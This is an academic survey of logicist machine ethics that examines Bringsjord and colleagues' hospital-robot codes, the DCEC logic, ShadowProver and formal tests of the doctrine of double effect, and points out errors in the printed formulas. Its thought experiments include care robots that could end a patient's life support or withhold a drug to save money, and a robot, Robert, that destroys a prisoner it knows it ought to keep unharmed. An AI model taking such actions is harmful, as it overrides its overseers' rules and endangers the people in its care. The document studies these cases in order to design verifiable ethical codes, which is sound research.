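The example used by Bringsjord and colleagues takes place in 2020, in an intensive care unit where two robots work overnight. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. It could end the life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die (an action labelled "term"). Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. It could delay the drug to save the hospital money (labelled "delay").

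There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for robot 1, and J* extends it to robot 2. O (here the name of a code, not the obligation operator) is a code of common decency for robot 2, and O* extends it to robot 1. The outcomes, from best to worst, are +!! (neither robot does harm), − (only the drug is late), −! (only life support ends) and −!! (both happen).

| Code | Duty of robot 1 | Duty of robot 2 | Outcome if both do their duty | Is +!! provable? |
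|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | none | −! or −!! | no |
| J* | end life support | delay the drug | −!! | no |
| O | none | give the drug on time | +!! or −! | no |
| O* | keep life support on | give the drug on time | +!! | yes |

The proof for O* is short:

1. O* is in force (assumption).
2. ⊗₁¬term (from 1).
3. ⊗₂¬delay (from 1, since O* includes O).
4. [1]¬term and [2]¬delay (from 2 and 3, if the robots do what they ought).
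5. +!! (from 4 and the description of the outcomes).

Step 4 needs a premise because agents in this logic can violate their duties. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, which they write as ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢA → [i]A, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to A, then it sees to A. They intend this to cover only especially serious duties, but under the axioms as van Berkel and Lyon state them, every duty is stringent. If ⊗ᵢA is true, it is possible, so by the axiom of fixed duties it is settled. By the axiom of settled truths, the agent then ought to see to it that ⊗ᵢA, which is ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢA. The premise therefore amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do.

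The premise cannot be a theorem of this logic, although Bringsjord and colleagues liken it to a theorem of ordinary modal logic. Lyon and van Berkel describe a cyclist in London, Jade, who ought to keep left, could keep left and chooses not to. Her case satisfies all the axioms but violates the premise. So the proof shows only that neither patient comes to harm if both robots obey O*. The rule about acting only on proofs is supposed to ensure that they obey, but the example doesn't test that rule. It compares codes by their outcomes and doesn't check whether a particular act is permissible. If the overseers had installed J, robot 1 could have proved that it was permitted, and even obliged, to end its patient's life support.

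### The same codes in Hyper

A German group, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, later gave the hospital problem to Hyper, an existing automatic prover. Their *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) replaced Horty's logic with SDL on the grounds that the two are not essentially different. Horty would presumably disagree, but the change makes little difference here because the codes list the robots' duties outright, so finding them doesn't require comparing the values of choices.

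They then translated SDL into ALC, a description logic. Description logics are languages for classifying things, with "concepts" for kinds of thing and "roles" for relations between things. In the translation, the things are possible worlds. A sentence becomes the concept of a world where it is true, and accessibility becomes a role r:

□A becomes ∀r.A, "every world r leads to is an A-world".

◇A becomes ∃r.A, "some world r leads to is an A-world".

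Axiom D becomes ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤, "from every world, r leads somewhere".

A further step turns these into clauses, implications with "and" on the left and "or" on the right. For instance, robot 1's duty under O* amounts to

O*(x) ∧ r(x, y) ∧ term(y) → ⊥

where ⊥ is a contradiction. In words, if O* is in force at x, and y is ideal from the standpoint of x, then life support does not end at y. Hyper tries to build a model of the clauses, and if every attempt runs into a contradiction, there is none. Since it is a decision procedure for this description logic, it always reaches an answer.

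To test O*, Furbach and colleagues combined the codes and the descriptions of the outcomes with the assumptions that O* is in force and that ◇¬(+!!), meaning that the best outcome fails to occur in some ideal world. They also had to put a □ in front of each outcome description, which would otherwise apply only to the actual world. Hyper found the combination unsatisfiable, so O* guarantees the best outcome. The same test showed that J, J* and O do not. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) report that the run for O* took Hyper 2.596 seconds and Pellet, a description logic reasoner, 2.548 seconds.

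Furbach and colleagues proved □(+!!), which means that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, although they present the query as a test of whether that outcome "will come to pass". Their result is weaker than the conclusion of the 2006 proof, which is about what actually happens, and it doesn't require the assumption that the robots obey.

Hyper can also check whether a code is consistent and whether any norm in it is redundant, meaning that replacing the norm with its negation makes the code inconsistent. On a version of Chisholm's puzzle, Hyper found the same contradiction and redundant lines that philosophers had found by hand. Furbach and colleagues preferred to write conditional norms as P → □Q. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, by Furbach and Schon (2014), describes a drawback of this form. Given the rule that a card with an A on one side ought to have a 4 on the other, someone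 who sees a 7 should conclude that there ought not to be an A on the back. This conclusion does not follow from the formula, so Furbach and Schon had to add it as a second norm. An engineer who writes a hospital code in this form would also have to notice and add such missing norms.

### Divine commands and neutrality

Bringsjord and colleagues expressed no preference among ethical theories. They mentioned utilitarianism, Kantianism and divine command theory, on which acts are obligatory because God commands them. They suggested that a hospital could mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing. Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor later proposed a divine command logic for robots based on Chisholm's logic of requirement, whose basic idea is that one state of affairs requires another.

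Divine command theory is a good test of neutrality because it rejects the idea behind Horty's definition, that duties depend on the values of outcomes. The general method passes because it lets the overseers choose the logic. It is less clear that any one logic is neutral. One could keep Murakami's axioms and read the "ideal" choices as the commanded ones, since the axioms do not require outcomes to have numerical values. But "ought implies can" would then rule out commands that an agent cannot carry out, and the axioms together would rule out conflicting commands. Some believers would accept both restrictions, while others would regard them as theological claims that a logician should not settle.

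### Who did the ethics?

One could object that in the hospital example, the people who wrote the code had already made all the ethical judgments. They decided that it is wrong to kill one patient for the sake of five others, labelled the outcomes, and wrote O* to forbid exactly the two acts that prevent the best outcome. Murakami describes the system as picking out a code that produces a desirable outcome, but people had supplied the ranking it used. Bringsjord and colleagues themselves remark that the overseers will, one hopes, have required O* anyway.

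Bringsjord and colleagues would reply that the machine was meant to find consequences that people miss, not to choose the values. Code O sounds benevolent but leaves the patient on life support unprotected, which one sees only by considering both robots. Anyone can see this in a code of a few lines, but they allowed for up to four million formulas in a real application, including the facts about the setting. The case for the prover therefore rests on codes far larger than the example, and a run of under three seconds on four codes and four outcomes is little evidence about those. Bringsjord and colleagues also accept that the method is useless where people cannot formulate a code, and they advise against using robots for life-or-death work in such areas.

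The example is also simpler than most ethical codes in that it has no quantifiers. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that even the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, needs something like this:

∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊗ₓ¬p))

Here p ranges over states of affairs, so the formula goes well beyond the logic they had mechanised. The law would also have to be limited to injuries the robot can prevent. Otherwise, given that ought implies can, it follows that every robot can prevent every injury to every human being.

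## A quantified modal logic for beliefs, intentions and duties, 2008 to 2019

Asimov's law is about what robots do, but some moral principles also depend on what an agent believes or intends. Under the doctrine of double effect, for instance, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that shortens life only if the doctor does not intend the death. In 2008 Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the cognitive event calculi, a family of logics for such mental states, and applied them to the false-belief task, a psychological test in which children predict where someone will look for an object that has moved without that person's knowledge. The group's logic for ethics, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), belongs to this family.

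### The killer and the owner of the knife

First-order logic is extensional, which means that if two expressions refer to the same thing, one can replace the other anywhere without changing what is true. Adding "knows" and "intends" as ordinary predicates would be simpler than using a modal logic, but such substitution then causes problems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, derive a contradiction from it in five lines. K(a, φ) means that a knows that φ.

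1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) (premise)
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) (premise)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (premise)
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3, replacing equals with equals)
5. ⊥ (from 2 and 4)

The premises describe an ordinary stage in a murder investigation, when the detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but hasn't yet found out that Moe owns it. All three premises can be true together, so the mistake must be in step 4.

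Intention causes the same problem. Suppose a nurse intends to inject the drug in the left-hand syringe, but someone has switched the syringes, so the drug in the left-hand syringe is the poison. If "intends" is an ordinary predicate, it follows that the nurse intends to inject the poison. A modal logic avoids this because its operators apply to whole sentences, and its rules need not allow replacing a term in those sentences with another term for the same thing.

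### Events, fluents and operators

DCEC is a sorted logic, so every term has a type:

| Sort | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | people, robots and other actors | the robot r |
| Moment | times | nine o'clock |
| Event | things that happen | a fire alarm |
| ActionType | kinds of act | sedating Ana |
| Action | an agent's performance of an act, which is also an event | r's sedating Ana |
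| Fluent | conditions that can start and stop holding | Ana is asleep |

The part without modal operators is the event calculus, an existing first-order theory of change. Its main formulas are happens(e, t), holds(f, t), initiates(e, f, t) and terminates(e, f, t). A fluent holds at a time if an earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since. For example, if the robot sedates Ana at nine and a fire alarm wakes her at eleven, she is asleep at ten but not at noon. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) notes that one could use the situation calculus instead.

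Each modal operator takes a time, and most also take an agent. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ. B, D, I and P work the same way for believing, desiring, intending and perceiving, so P no longer stands for permission. S(a, b, t, φ) means that a tells b at t that φ, and C(t, φ) means that φ is common knowledge at t. Operators can be nested, as in "the robot believes that the nurse intends to leave".

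The dyadic obligation operator O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, if φ holds, agent a ought to do χ. In the grammar, χ must be either a statement that an agent performs some act or the negation of such a statement. This excludes Ross's paradox, because one cannot write that the letter ought to be mailed or burned. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord break the restriction in their trolley example, where the agent's duty is that neither of two people is ever dead. Even without the restriction, Ross's conclusion does not follow, because DCEC has no rule for deriving a weaker duty from a stronger one. For the same reason, one cannot derive a duty to send an invoice from a duty to send a letter and an invoice.

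### Requirements for the logic and the prover

Govindarajulu and colleagues derive their requirements from a version of double effect that also covers self-sacrifice. They want four things from the logic:

- Several kinds of operator, because the principle mentions beliefs, intentions and obligations together.
- Operators with times, because what matters is what the agent intends when it acts, and not what it intended yesterday.
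- Beliefs about oneself as oneself, which philosophers call *de se* beliefs. The principle allows an agent to use harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself. A robot might know that the falling beam will crush robot 7 without knowing that it is robot 7. In DCEC, a star on the agent's name (a*) marks this way of thinking of oneself.
- Quantifiers, for comparing acts.

They also want the prover to have built-in theories of arithmetic and causation, so that it can work out consequences efficiently. It should explain its reasoning in a form that people can check. It should also be able to find the most ethical act in a situation, as well as prove that a proposed act is ethical.

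Govindarajulu and colleagues leave uncertainty and counterfactuals off the list because researchers had discussed them less, although they accept that some ethical theories may need them. This seems a weak reason, since a hospital robot usually has to act on uncertain information.

### Three rules

The same paper contains a small calculus that meets all the requirements on the logic except the one about *de se* beliefs. It has operators for belief and obligation, and a new one, G(a, t, ψ), which means that a has the goal ψ at t. There are three rules of inference:

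- Resolution: from "A or B" and "not A or C", infer "B or C". If the two A's differ only in their variables, one first fills in the variables to make them match.
- Belief: if a believes "A or B" at one time and "not A or C" at another, then a believes "B or C" at any time that is not earlier than either.
- Obligation: from B(a, φ) and B(a, O(a, φ, ψ)), infer G(a, ψ). In words, an agent that believes φ, and believes that it ought to ψ if φ, has the goal ψ. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the times out of this rule.

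For instance, from "Ana is asleep or asking for help" and "everyone either is not asking for help or gets an answer", resolution derives "Ana is asleep or gets an answer". In 2006 the group had preferred natural deduction because few people can follow resolution proofs. DCEC still uses natural deduction, but a resolution-based prover will make it harder to meet the requirement for explanations.

### Shadowing

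A first-order prover can be made to reason about modal formulas in two simple ways. The first treats the operators as predicates, which is fastest but leads to contradictions like the one about the knife. The second writes out all the rules of the modal logic as first-order axioms about named formulas, much as the group had proposed for the hospital robots in 2006. This is accurate but, in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's words, "excruciatingly slow".

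Their program, ShadowProver, uses a third method, shadowing. It replaces each modal formula with a single letter, always the same letter for the same formula, and gives the result to an ordinary first-order prover called SNARK. If SNARK finds no proof, ShadowProver goes back to the original formulas, applies whatever modal rules it can, adds the results to the premises and tries again. It stops when it has a proof or when the rules produce nothing new.

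Suppose we want to prove that a robot r moves to bed 4, from these premises:

1. B(r, 1, Asks(ana))
2. B(r, 1, O(r, 1, Asks(ana), Answered(ana)))
3. G(r, 1, Answered(ana)) → Moves(r, bed4)

In the first round, SNARK receives p, q and g → Moves(r, bed4). It finds no proof, because g might be false. ShadowProver then applies the obligation rule to the original premises 1 and 2, which gives a fourth line:

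4. G(r, 1, Answered(ana))

In the second round, SNARK receives the same three formulas and g, and derives Moves(r, bed4) in one step.

Shadowing also blocks the proof about the knife. It turns the first two premises into p and ¬q, which contain no names, so the fact that Moe owns the knife has no effect on them. If the detective learns that Moe owns the knife, the modal rules correctly yield that the detective knows Moe is the killer.

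The published algorithm can run forever even when one modal step would complete the proof. ShadowProver takes a modal step only after SNARK reports failure, and because first-order logic is undecidable, SNARK may never stop searching in the first round. An implementation therefore needs a time limit for each round, and the limit has to grow so that the program does not miss long proofs.

Quantifiers outside an operator cause a more serious problem. Suppose the robot believes of each patient that they are awake, and visits everyone it believes to be awake:

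∀x (Patient(x) → B(r, 1, Awake(x)))

∀x (B(r, 1, Awake(x)) → Visits(r, x))

If the letter p replaces the belief formula, these become ∀x (Patient(x) → p) and ∀x (p → Visits(r, x)). If Ana is a patient, p follows, and p implies that the robot visits everyone. To prevent this, p would have to keep a place for x. But then one could put "the owner of the knife" in that place and replace it with "Moe", so the logic would also have to restrict which names can go there. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe their algorithm as a sketch, and the software may treat such formulas differently.

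In 2019 they left proving the algorithm sound and complete to future work, and the published version would apparently need changes first. They also had not compared its speed with that of other provers, because no similar system for DCEC existed.

### Meaning without possible worlds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly reject possible worlds as an account of what the operators mean. In DCEC, an operator's meaning comes from the rules for using it in proofs, an approach known as proof-theoretic semantics. This makes it easy to extend the logic with new operators by supplying suitable rules.

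It also makes consistency harder to show. In SDL, one can show that the premises are consistent by finding a model of them. DCEC has no models for its modal operators, so one has to prove that no series of inferences ends in a contradiction, or translate the logic into another that is known to be consistent. The rival approach, which embeds deontic logics in higher-order logic, keeps possible worlds and can therefore use model finders.

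Some such proof is necessary because a set of rules can easily contain a disastrous one. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Each resembles a rule for an ordinary connective, but together they make everything provable. DCEC has a less exotic example. Its rule for reasoning with known conditionals is, in outline,

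K(a, t₁, φ → ψ) → (K(a, t₂, φ) → K(a, t₃, ψ))

As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print it, the rule allows t₃ to be earlier than t₂. Every agent knows that if Ana is ill, then Ana is ill. The rule therefore implies that an agent who knows at ten o'clock that Ana is ill already knew it at nine, so nobody can ever learn anything. They presumably meant to require that t₃ is not earlier than the other times. Someone who tried to build a model of an agent learning something would have noticed the omission at once.

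At a workshop in March 2019, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presented a semantics for a fragment of the logic (*Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, 2019). The group was still using DCEC and ShadowProver in January 2024, when Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues emphasised that software can automatically check every proof their agents produce (*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, 2024). Such a check confirms that each step follows the rules, but the rules could still be inconsistent.

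### Agents who never overlook anything

In DCEC, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If it believes the axioms of arithmetic, it believes every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that people are not like this, and say the rule fits organisations and other deliberate, strategic actors better.

For ethics, the main drawback is that the logic cannot represent an honest oversight. Suppose a nurse believes that Ana is taking one drug, that the doctor has just prescribed another, and that the two together are fatal, but doesn't connect these facts. In DCEC, it still follows that the nurse believes the prescription will kill Ana. This would make an oversight look like a knowing killing, and the difference matters to most moral theories and to the criminal law.

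Beliefs also last forever, because the rule lets an agent carry any belief forward to a later time and no rule removes one. A formula can include the time it is about, so changes in the world cause no difficulty. For example, "asleep at ten" and "awake at noon" are compatible. But if the robot believes that a doctor approved a dose at eight, and then learns that no doctor did, its beliefs contradict each other. It therefore believes everything, including that it ought to give the dose and that it ought not to.

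The group's later work addresses conflicts of this kind. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers an agent solving an ethical problem using other agents' reports, which may conflict. The 2024 article adds an inductive calculus, IDCEC, and a second program, ShadowAdjudicator, which weighs competing arguments by how likely their conclusions are and can revise its result when new arguments are added. For example, one person might report a blue cube on a table while another, looking through glasses, reports an orange sphere. A robot on a ward would often need to settle such disagreements before applying any ethical rule.

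### A robot with weakness of will

DCEC also has a rule that turns duties into intentions. If an agent believes that φ, believes that it ought to do χ if φ, and really does have this duty, then it intends to do χ:

B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)), O(a, t, φ, χ) ⟹ I(a, t, χ)

People often do not do what they believe they ought to do, a failing that philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The same group had already formalised it. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argued that a robot can't suffer the full human form, which they thought requires consciousness, but that a badly engineered robot could have a purely intellectual version. On their definition, an agent is akratic in doing a forbidden act if:

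1. it believes that it ought to do another, obligatory act;
2. it desires to do the forbidden act;
3. doing the forbidden act rules out doing the obligatory one;
4. it knows this;
5. at the time, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do;
6. it does the forbidden act;
7. it does so because of the desire;
8. it later believes that it ought to have done the obligatory act instead.

In the formal version of condition 5, "overrides" means that the agent intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one. The group admitted that this leaves out the surge of emotion people feel when they give in to temptation. In the formal version of condition 7, "because of" means that one can prove the agent does the act if its desire is among the premises, but not if the desire is removed.

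Their example is Robert, a small humanoid robot with orders to detain enemy robots called "sparkbots" without harming them. A sparkbot once knocked Robert over, and Robert wants revenge. In one version, Robert proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner and then does so anyway. This happens because Robert's makers installed a self-defence module and later added one for handling prisoners. Each module seemed safe separately, but the combination was not. In the other version, Robert does not take revenge, because an ethical system built into its operating system controls what it does.

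Robert's case contradicts the rule that turns duties into intentions. Robert believes it has a prisoner, believes it ought to hold the prisoner unharmed, and actually ought to do so. The rule therefore implies that Robert intends to hold the prisoner unharmed, but condition 5 says that it does not intend this. So when the duty is real and the robot knows it applies, the robot can satisfy the definition of akrasia only if its premises are contradictory.

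Another rule makes this worse by stating that an agent that intends an act perceives itself doing it. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) include it in a list of rules reproduced in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. In DCEC, whatever an agent perceives it knows, and whatever it knows is true, so every intended act happens. In an example from their slides, a robot knows that diving to save someone would do a great deal of good and is not its duty. The prover derives that the robot intends to dive, and then that it does. Together, this rule and the earlier one imply that anyone who recognises a real duty carries it out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that their dyadic operator blocks the standard contradictions of SDL, but these two rules bring one back in Chisholm's puzzle, one of the best known. If Jones knows that he ought to help his neighbours, he goes to help them, which contradicts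 the premise that he stays at home.

Some philosophers would accept the rule that turns duties into intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* attributes a similar view to R. M. Hare, who thought it impossible to do one thing while genuinely and fully believing that one ought to do another. On this view, people who seem akratic have lost their belief at the crucial moment. Thero (2024), in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, calls this "Greek" akrasia and distinguishes it from the "Augustinian" kind, in which the will fails although the belief remains. The 2014 paper, which Thero co-wrote, formalised the Augustinian kind. DCEC has difficulty with the Greek kind too, because an agent in this logic can never lose a belief.

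The group could reply that the rule describes how a well-designed robot should work, and that akrasia results from engineering mistakes. This is reasonable for the robot's own decisions, but the rule applies to every agent. A robot that used it to reason about people would predict that a nurse who knows she ought to wash her hands always intends to. The obligation rule in the 2019 calculus is easier to accept because its conclusion is only that the agent has a goal, and an agent can have a goal without acting on it.

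## Proving that an act meets the doctrine of double effect, 2017 to 2019

The doctrine of double effect is a natural test for DCEC because it depends on an agent's intentions as well as the results of its acts. Under the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good (*Doctrine of Double Effect*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

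Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also chose the doctrine because many legal systems use it and ordinary people seem to follow it. They cite a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, who asked many people about trolley problems and found that their answers fitted the doctrine whatever their ethical views. But they also cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge a similar dilemma differently when the agent is a robot. Evidence about how people judge one another is therefore only a rough guide to what they would want from a machine.

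### Five conditions and four formulas

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version, an act complies with the doctrine if and only if:

- C1: the act is not forbidden;
- C2: its net utility is greater than some positive amount γ;
- C3a: the agent intends only the good effects;
- C3b: the agent intends none of the bad effects;
- C4: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- C5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

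The formal version has a clause for each, F1 to F5. Γ is the set of background premises, σ describes the situation, and H is the last moment that counts. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it has none. The function μ(f, y) gives the utility of the fluent f at moment y. A good fluent has positive utility and a bad one negative. The act α starts the fluents in the set α_I and ends those in α_T. In the paper's published preprint, the formulas are:

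F1: Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

F2: Γ ⊢ Σ (Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_I − Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_T) > γ, where the outer sum runs over the moments y from t+1 to H

F3a: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, holds(f, y)) for some good f in α_I, or I(a, t, ¬holds(f, y)) for some bad f in α_T

F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, holds(f, y)) for every bad f in α_I, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬holds(f, y)) for every good f in α_T

F4: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(f, t₁), holds(g, t₂)) for every bad f and good g that hold after the act

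The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". F4 has three more versions, which cover effects where a fluent does not hold. F2 subtracts the utility of what the act ends, so ending something bad counts as a gain.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give no formula for F5. They regard the condition as an important part of the doctrine, but it concerns what the agent would prefer if things were different, and reasoning about such counterfactuals is computationally hard. They also paraphrase C5 as "the action is unavoidable", which is a different condition, since people can regret an avoidable act or enjoy an unavoidable one.

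The omission matters because no other clause compares the act with its alternatives. Suppose the agent could stop a runaway trolley with a brake and harm nobody. Diverting the trolley instead, which saves two people but kills one, can still satisfy F1 to F4.

### When one effect is a means to another

The event calculus has no notion of a means, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define one by imagining the world without the things involved in the harm. To find out whether f is a means to a later effect g:

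1. List every name and function expression in f. For hungry(jack) the list is just "jack".
2. Remove from Γ every formula that contains something on the list.
3. See whether g still comes about. If it does not, f was a means to g.

In their example, someone throws a stone at a window. The window doesn't break without the stone, so throwing the stone is a means to breaking it. They concede that the definition is less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. If someone hits a window with a bat, for example, the test removes the window as well as the bat.

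In medicine, the harm and the benefit usually involve the same object, the patient. Suppose a robot gives Ana a drug that makes her sick for an hour and then cures her. The test removes every formula about Ana, including the one about giving her the drug. In the event calculus, a fluent is false unless something makes it hold, so the verdict can depend on how the programmer writes the benefit, even when that choice has no moral content. If the programmer writes it as cured(ana), the benefit no longer comes about after the removal, so Ana's sickness counts as a means to her cure and the drug fails F4. If the programmer writes it as the end of ill(ana), Ana is still not ill after the removal, because no remaining formula makes her ill, so her sickness counts only as a side effect and the drug passes.

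### Switching and pushing

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two trolley problems. In both, a trolley on track 1 advances one position at each moment toward two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switching case, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill P3. In the pushing case, the agent has no switch but can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

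The premises include a duty to keep P1 and P2 alive at all times. Ideally the agent would derive this duty from more basic premises, but participants in the human experiments were also told explicitly to save the pair. The agent knows its situation and believes it has the duty, so by the DCEC rule that turns duties into intentions, it intends to keep both people alive.

Following the English versions of the clauses, the two cases come out like this:

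| Clause | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| F1, not forbidden | holds, since no premise forbids switching | holds, since no premise forbids pushing |
| F2, enough net good | holds, with two deaths averted and one caused | holds, with two deaths averted and one caused |
| F3a, a good effect intended | holds, since the agent intends P1 and P2 to live | holds, for the same reason |
| F3b, no bad effect intended | holds, since nothing implies an intention that P3 die | holds, for the same reason |
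| F4, harm not a means | holds, since without P3 the diverted trolley still misses the pair | fails, since without P3 nothing stops the trolley |

Only F4 separates the cases, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves report. The running times were short:

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
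| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. Checking F4 was probably quicker in the pushing case because a single harm that serves as a means is enough to violate it.

Pushing satisfies F3b because the simulated agent's intentions come from its duty, which concerns only P1 and P2, and no premise implies that an agent intends the steps of its own plan. This is surprising, since most people would think that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it intends the trolley to hit him. The verdicts differ only because of F4, a causal test that does not involve mental states.

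### Where the formulas and the English differ

The table follows the English because several of the printed formulas mean something else.

F1 has one negation too many. In DCEC, an act is forbidden if the agent ought not to perform it, so O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) means that α is forbidden. As printed, F1 requires that there be no proof that the act is *not* forbidden. If the premises are consistent, F1 therefore accepts an act that they explicitly forbid and rejects one that they explicitly state is not forbidden. Deleting the negation in front of O would make F1 match the English, since it would then require that there be no proof that the act is forbidden. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ would also work, but F1 would then require a proof that the act is not forbidden. The paper's list of what a verifier needs to know about a system contains a similar slip, where the entry for "prohibitions"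 is the formula for the absence of a prohibition.

F2 fails for switching if one applies the stated utilities literally. P1 and P2 are alive when the agent acts, so switching prevents their deaths rather than ending them, and their deaths are not in α_T. Switching starts the death of P3, which contributes −1 at every moment. Even if one leaves this death out by counting only the act's immediate effects, the sum is 0, still below the threshold of 0.5. F2 holds only if prevented deaths count as ended, which makes the sum 2 − 1 = 1 per moment. F3a needs the same correction, since no fluent in the example has positive utility and the only good effects are deaths that do not happen. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case with and without the act and used the results to compute F2, so their program probably compared the act with doing nothing.

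The printed definition of "means" keeps the wrong formulas. The paper defines ⊗(Γ, θ) as the formulas in Γ that contain nothing from the list θ, which are the ones that should be kept. But the definition then subtracts this set from Γ, leaving only the formulas that do contain something from θ. In the pushing case, these would describe where P3 lands but would normally not include the positions of the trolley and the other two people. The death of P1 would not follow from them, so pushing would pass F4. The definition also has "if ... then" where it needs "and", so an effect that never occurs counts as a means to everything later. This causes no error in F4, which covers only effects that do occur.

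Two smaller differences concern the strength of the conditions. C3a requires the agent to intend *only* good effects, whereas F3a requires the agent to intend at least one. The English gloss on F3a adds that F2 should still hold when all other good effects are removed, but the formula omits this condition. If only one good effect may remain, switching fails the condition, because one life saved and one lost give a net utility of 0. The condition works better if it keeps every good effect the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also write that a later horizon H gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more moments. But F2 adds up utility over time while γ stays fixed, so an act with a net benefit of 0.01 per moment passes F2 once H is 51 moments away.

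The reported verdicts match those the English clauses give, so the program presumably did not contain the worst of these errors. The trolley cases would not have exposed the error in F1, however. The paper's premises neither forbid nor permit switching or pushing, so both acts pass the printed clause as well as the version that requires that no prohibition be provable. A theorem prover can't detect this mismatch because it has only the formulas, not the sentences they are supposed to express. Deliberately easy cases would help more, such as adding a premise that forbids pushing and checking that F1 then fails.

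Even with the signs corrected, the complete test cannot be written in the language of DCEC, because its clauses refer to what has a proof from Γ. A programmer can apply the test to an agent, but the agent cannot itself reason that another agent's act complies with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted to be able to write "a knows that b knows that c's action is sanctioned", but left this to a later dialect. This version of DCEC also could not express that an agent complies in every situation, because that would require "for all" to range over formulas.

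### Triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for cases in which double effect seems too strict. In one case, a switch sends the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the people in danger, but a heavy man standing on the loop will stop it. The rescue works only because the trolley hits him, so his death is a means, yet many philosophers think it is permissible to throw the switch. On Kamm's view, the agent diverts the trolley *because* it will hit the man and so prevent the new danger that the loop creates, but not *in order to* hit him.

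Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means so long as the agent does not explicitly intend it, and they regard their own doctrine as stronger because of C4. Dropping F4 and keeping the rest does not produce triple effect, though their description implies that it should. Only F4 ruled out pushing a man in front of the trolley, so without it pushing him becomes permissible, which Kamm's doctrine forbids, as does double effect. To represent Kamm's distinction, one would need premises from which it follows that the pusher intends the man to be hit and the person at the switch does not. DCEC has the operators to state these intentions, but it is hard to find a general principle from which they follow.

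### Harm to oneself

If the agent jumps in front of the trolley instead of pushing someone else, its own death is a means to the rescue. The 2017 version therefore forbids the jump, although most people would admire it. To address this, Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a revised doctrine, DDE*, which allows bad effects as a means to good ones if the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself.

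The logic needs *de se* beliefs because of this exception. Suppose robot 7 watches a camera feed of a footbridge and opens a trapdoor under the robot it sees there, so that the robot falls and stops the trolley. It knows from the number on the casing that only robot 7 will be harmed, but it has forgotten its own number and thinks it is sacrificing a colleague. This act would count as self-sacrifice if the exception only required robot 7 to know that the harm falls on robot 7. With a starred name in the condition, the robot must know that the harm falls on "me", and it does not know this.

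The exception also does not cover someone who helps a willing volunteer to jump. Under a strict reading, it may not even cover a parent who jumps, since the parent's death also harms the children.

DDE* also changes C1 and C2 so that the agent only has to *believe* that the act is not forbidden and does enough good. A nurse who misreads a chart and gives a fatal dose can therefore comply. This makes DDE* better suited to judging whether an agent is to blame than to deciding whether a robot may act, because a robot with a faulty sensor could comply as easily as one with a good sensor.

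### Locking a gun

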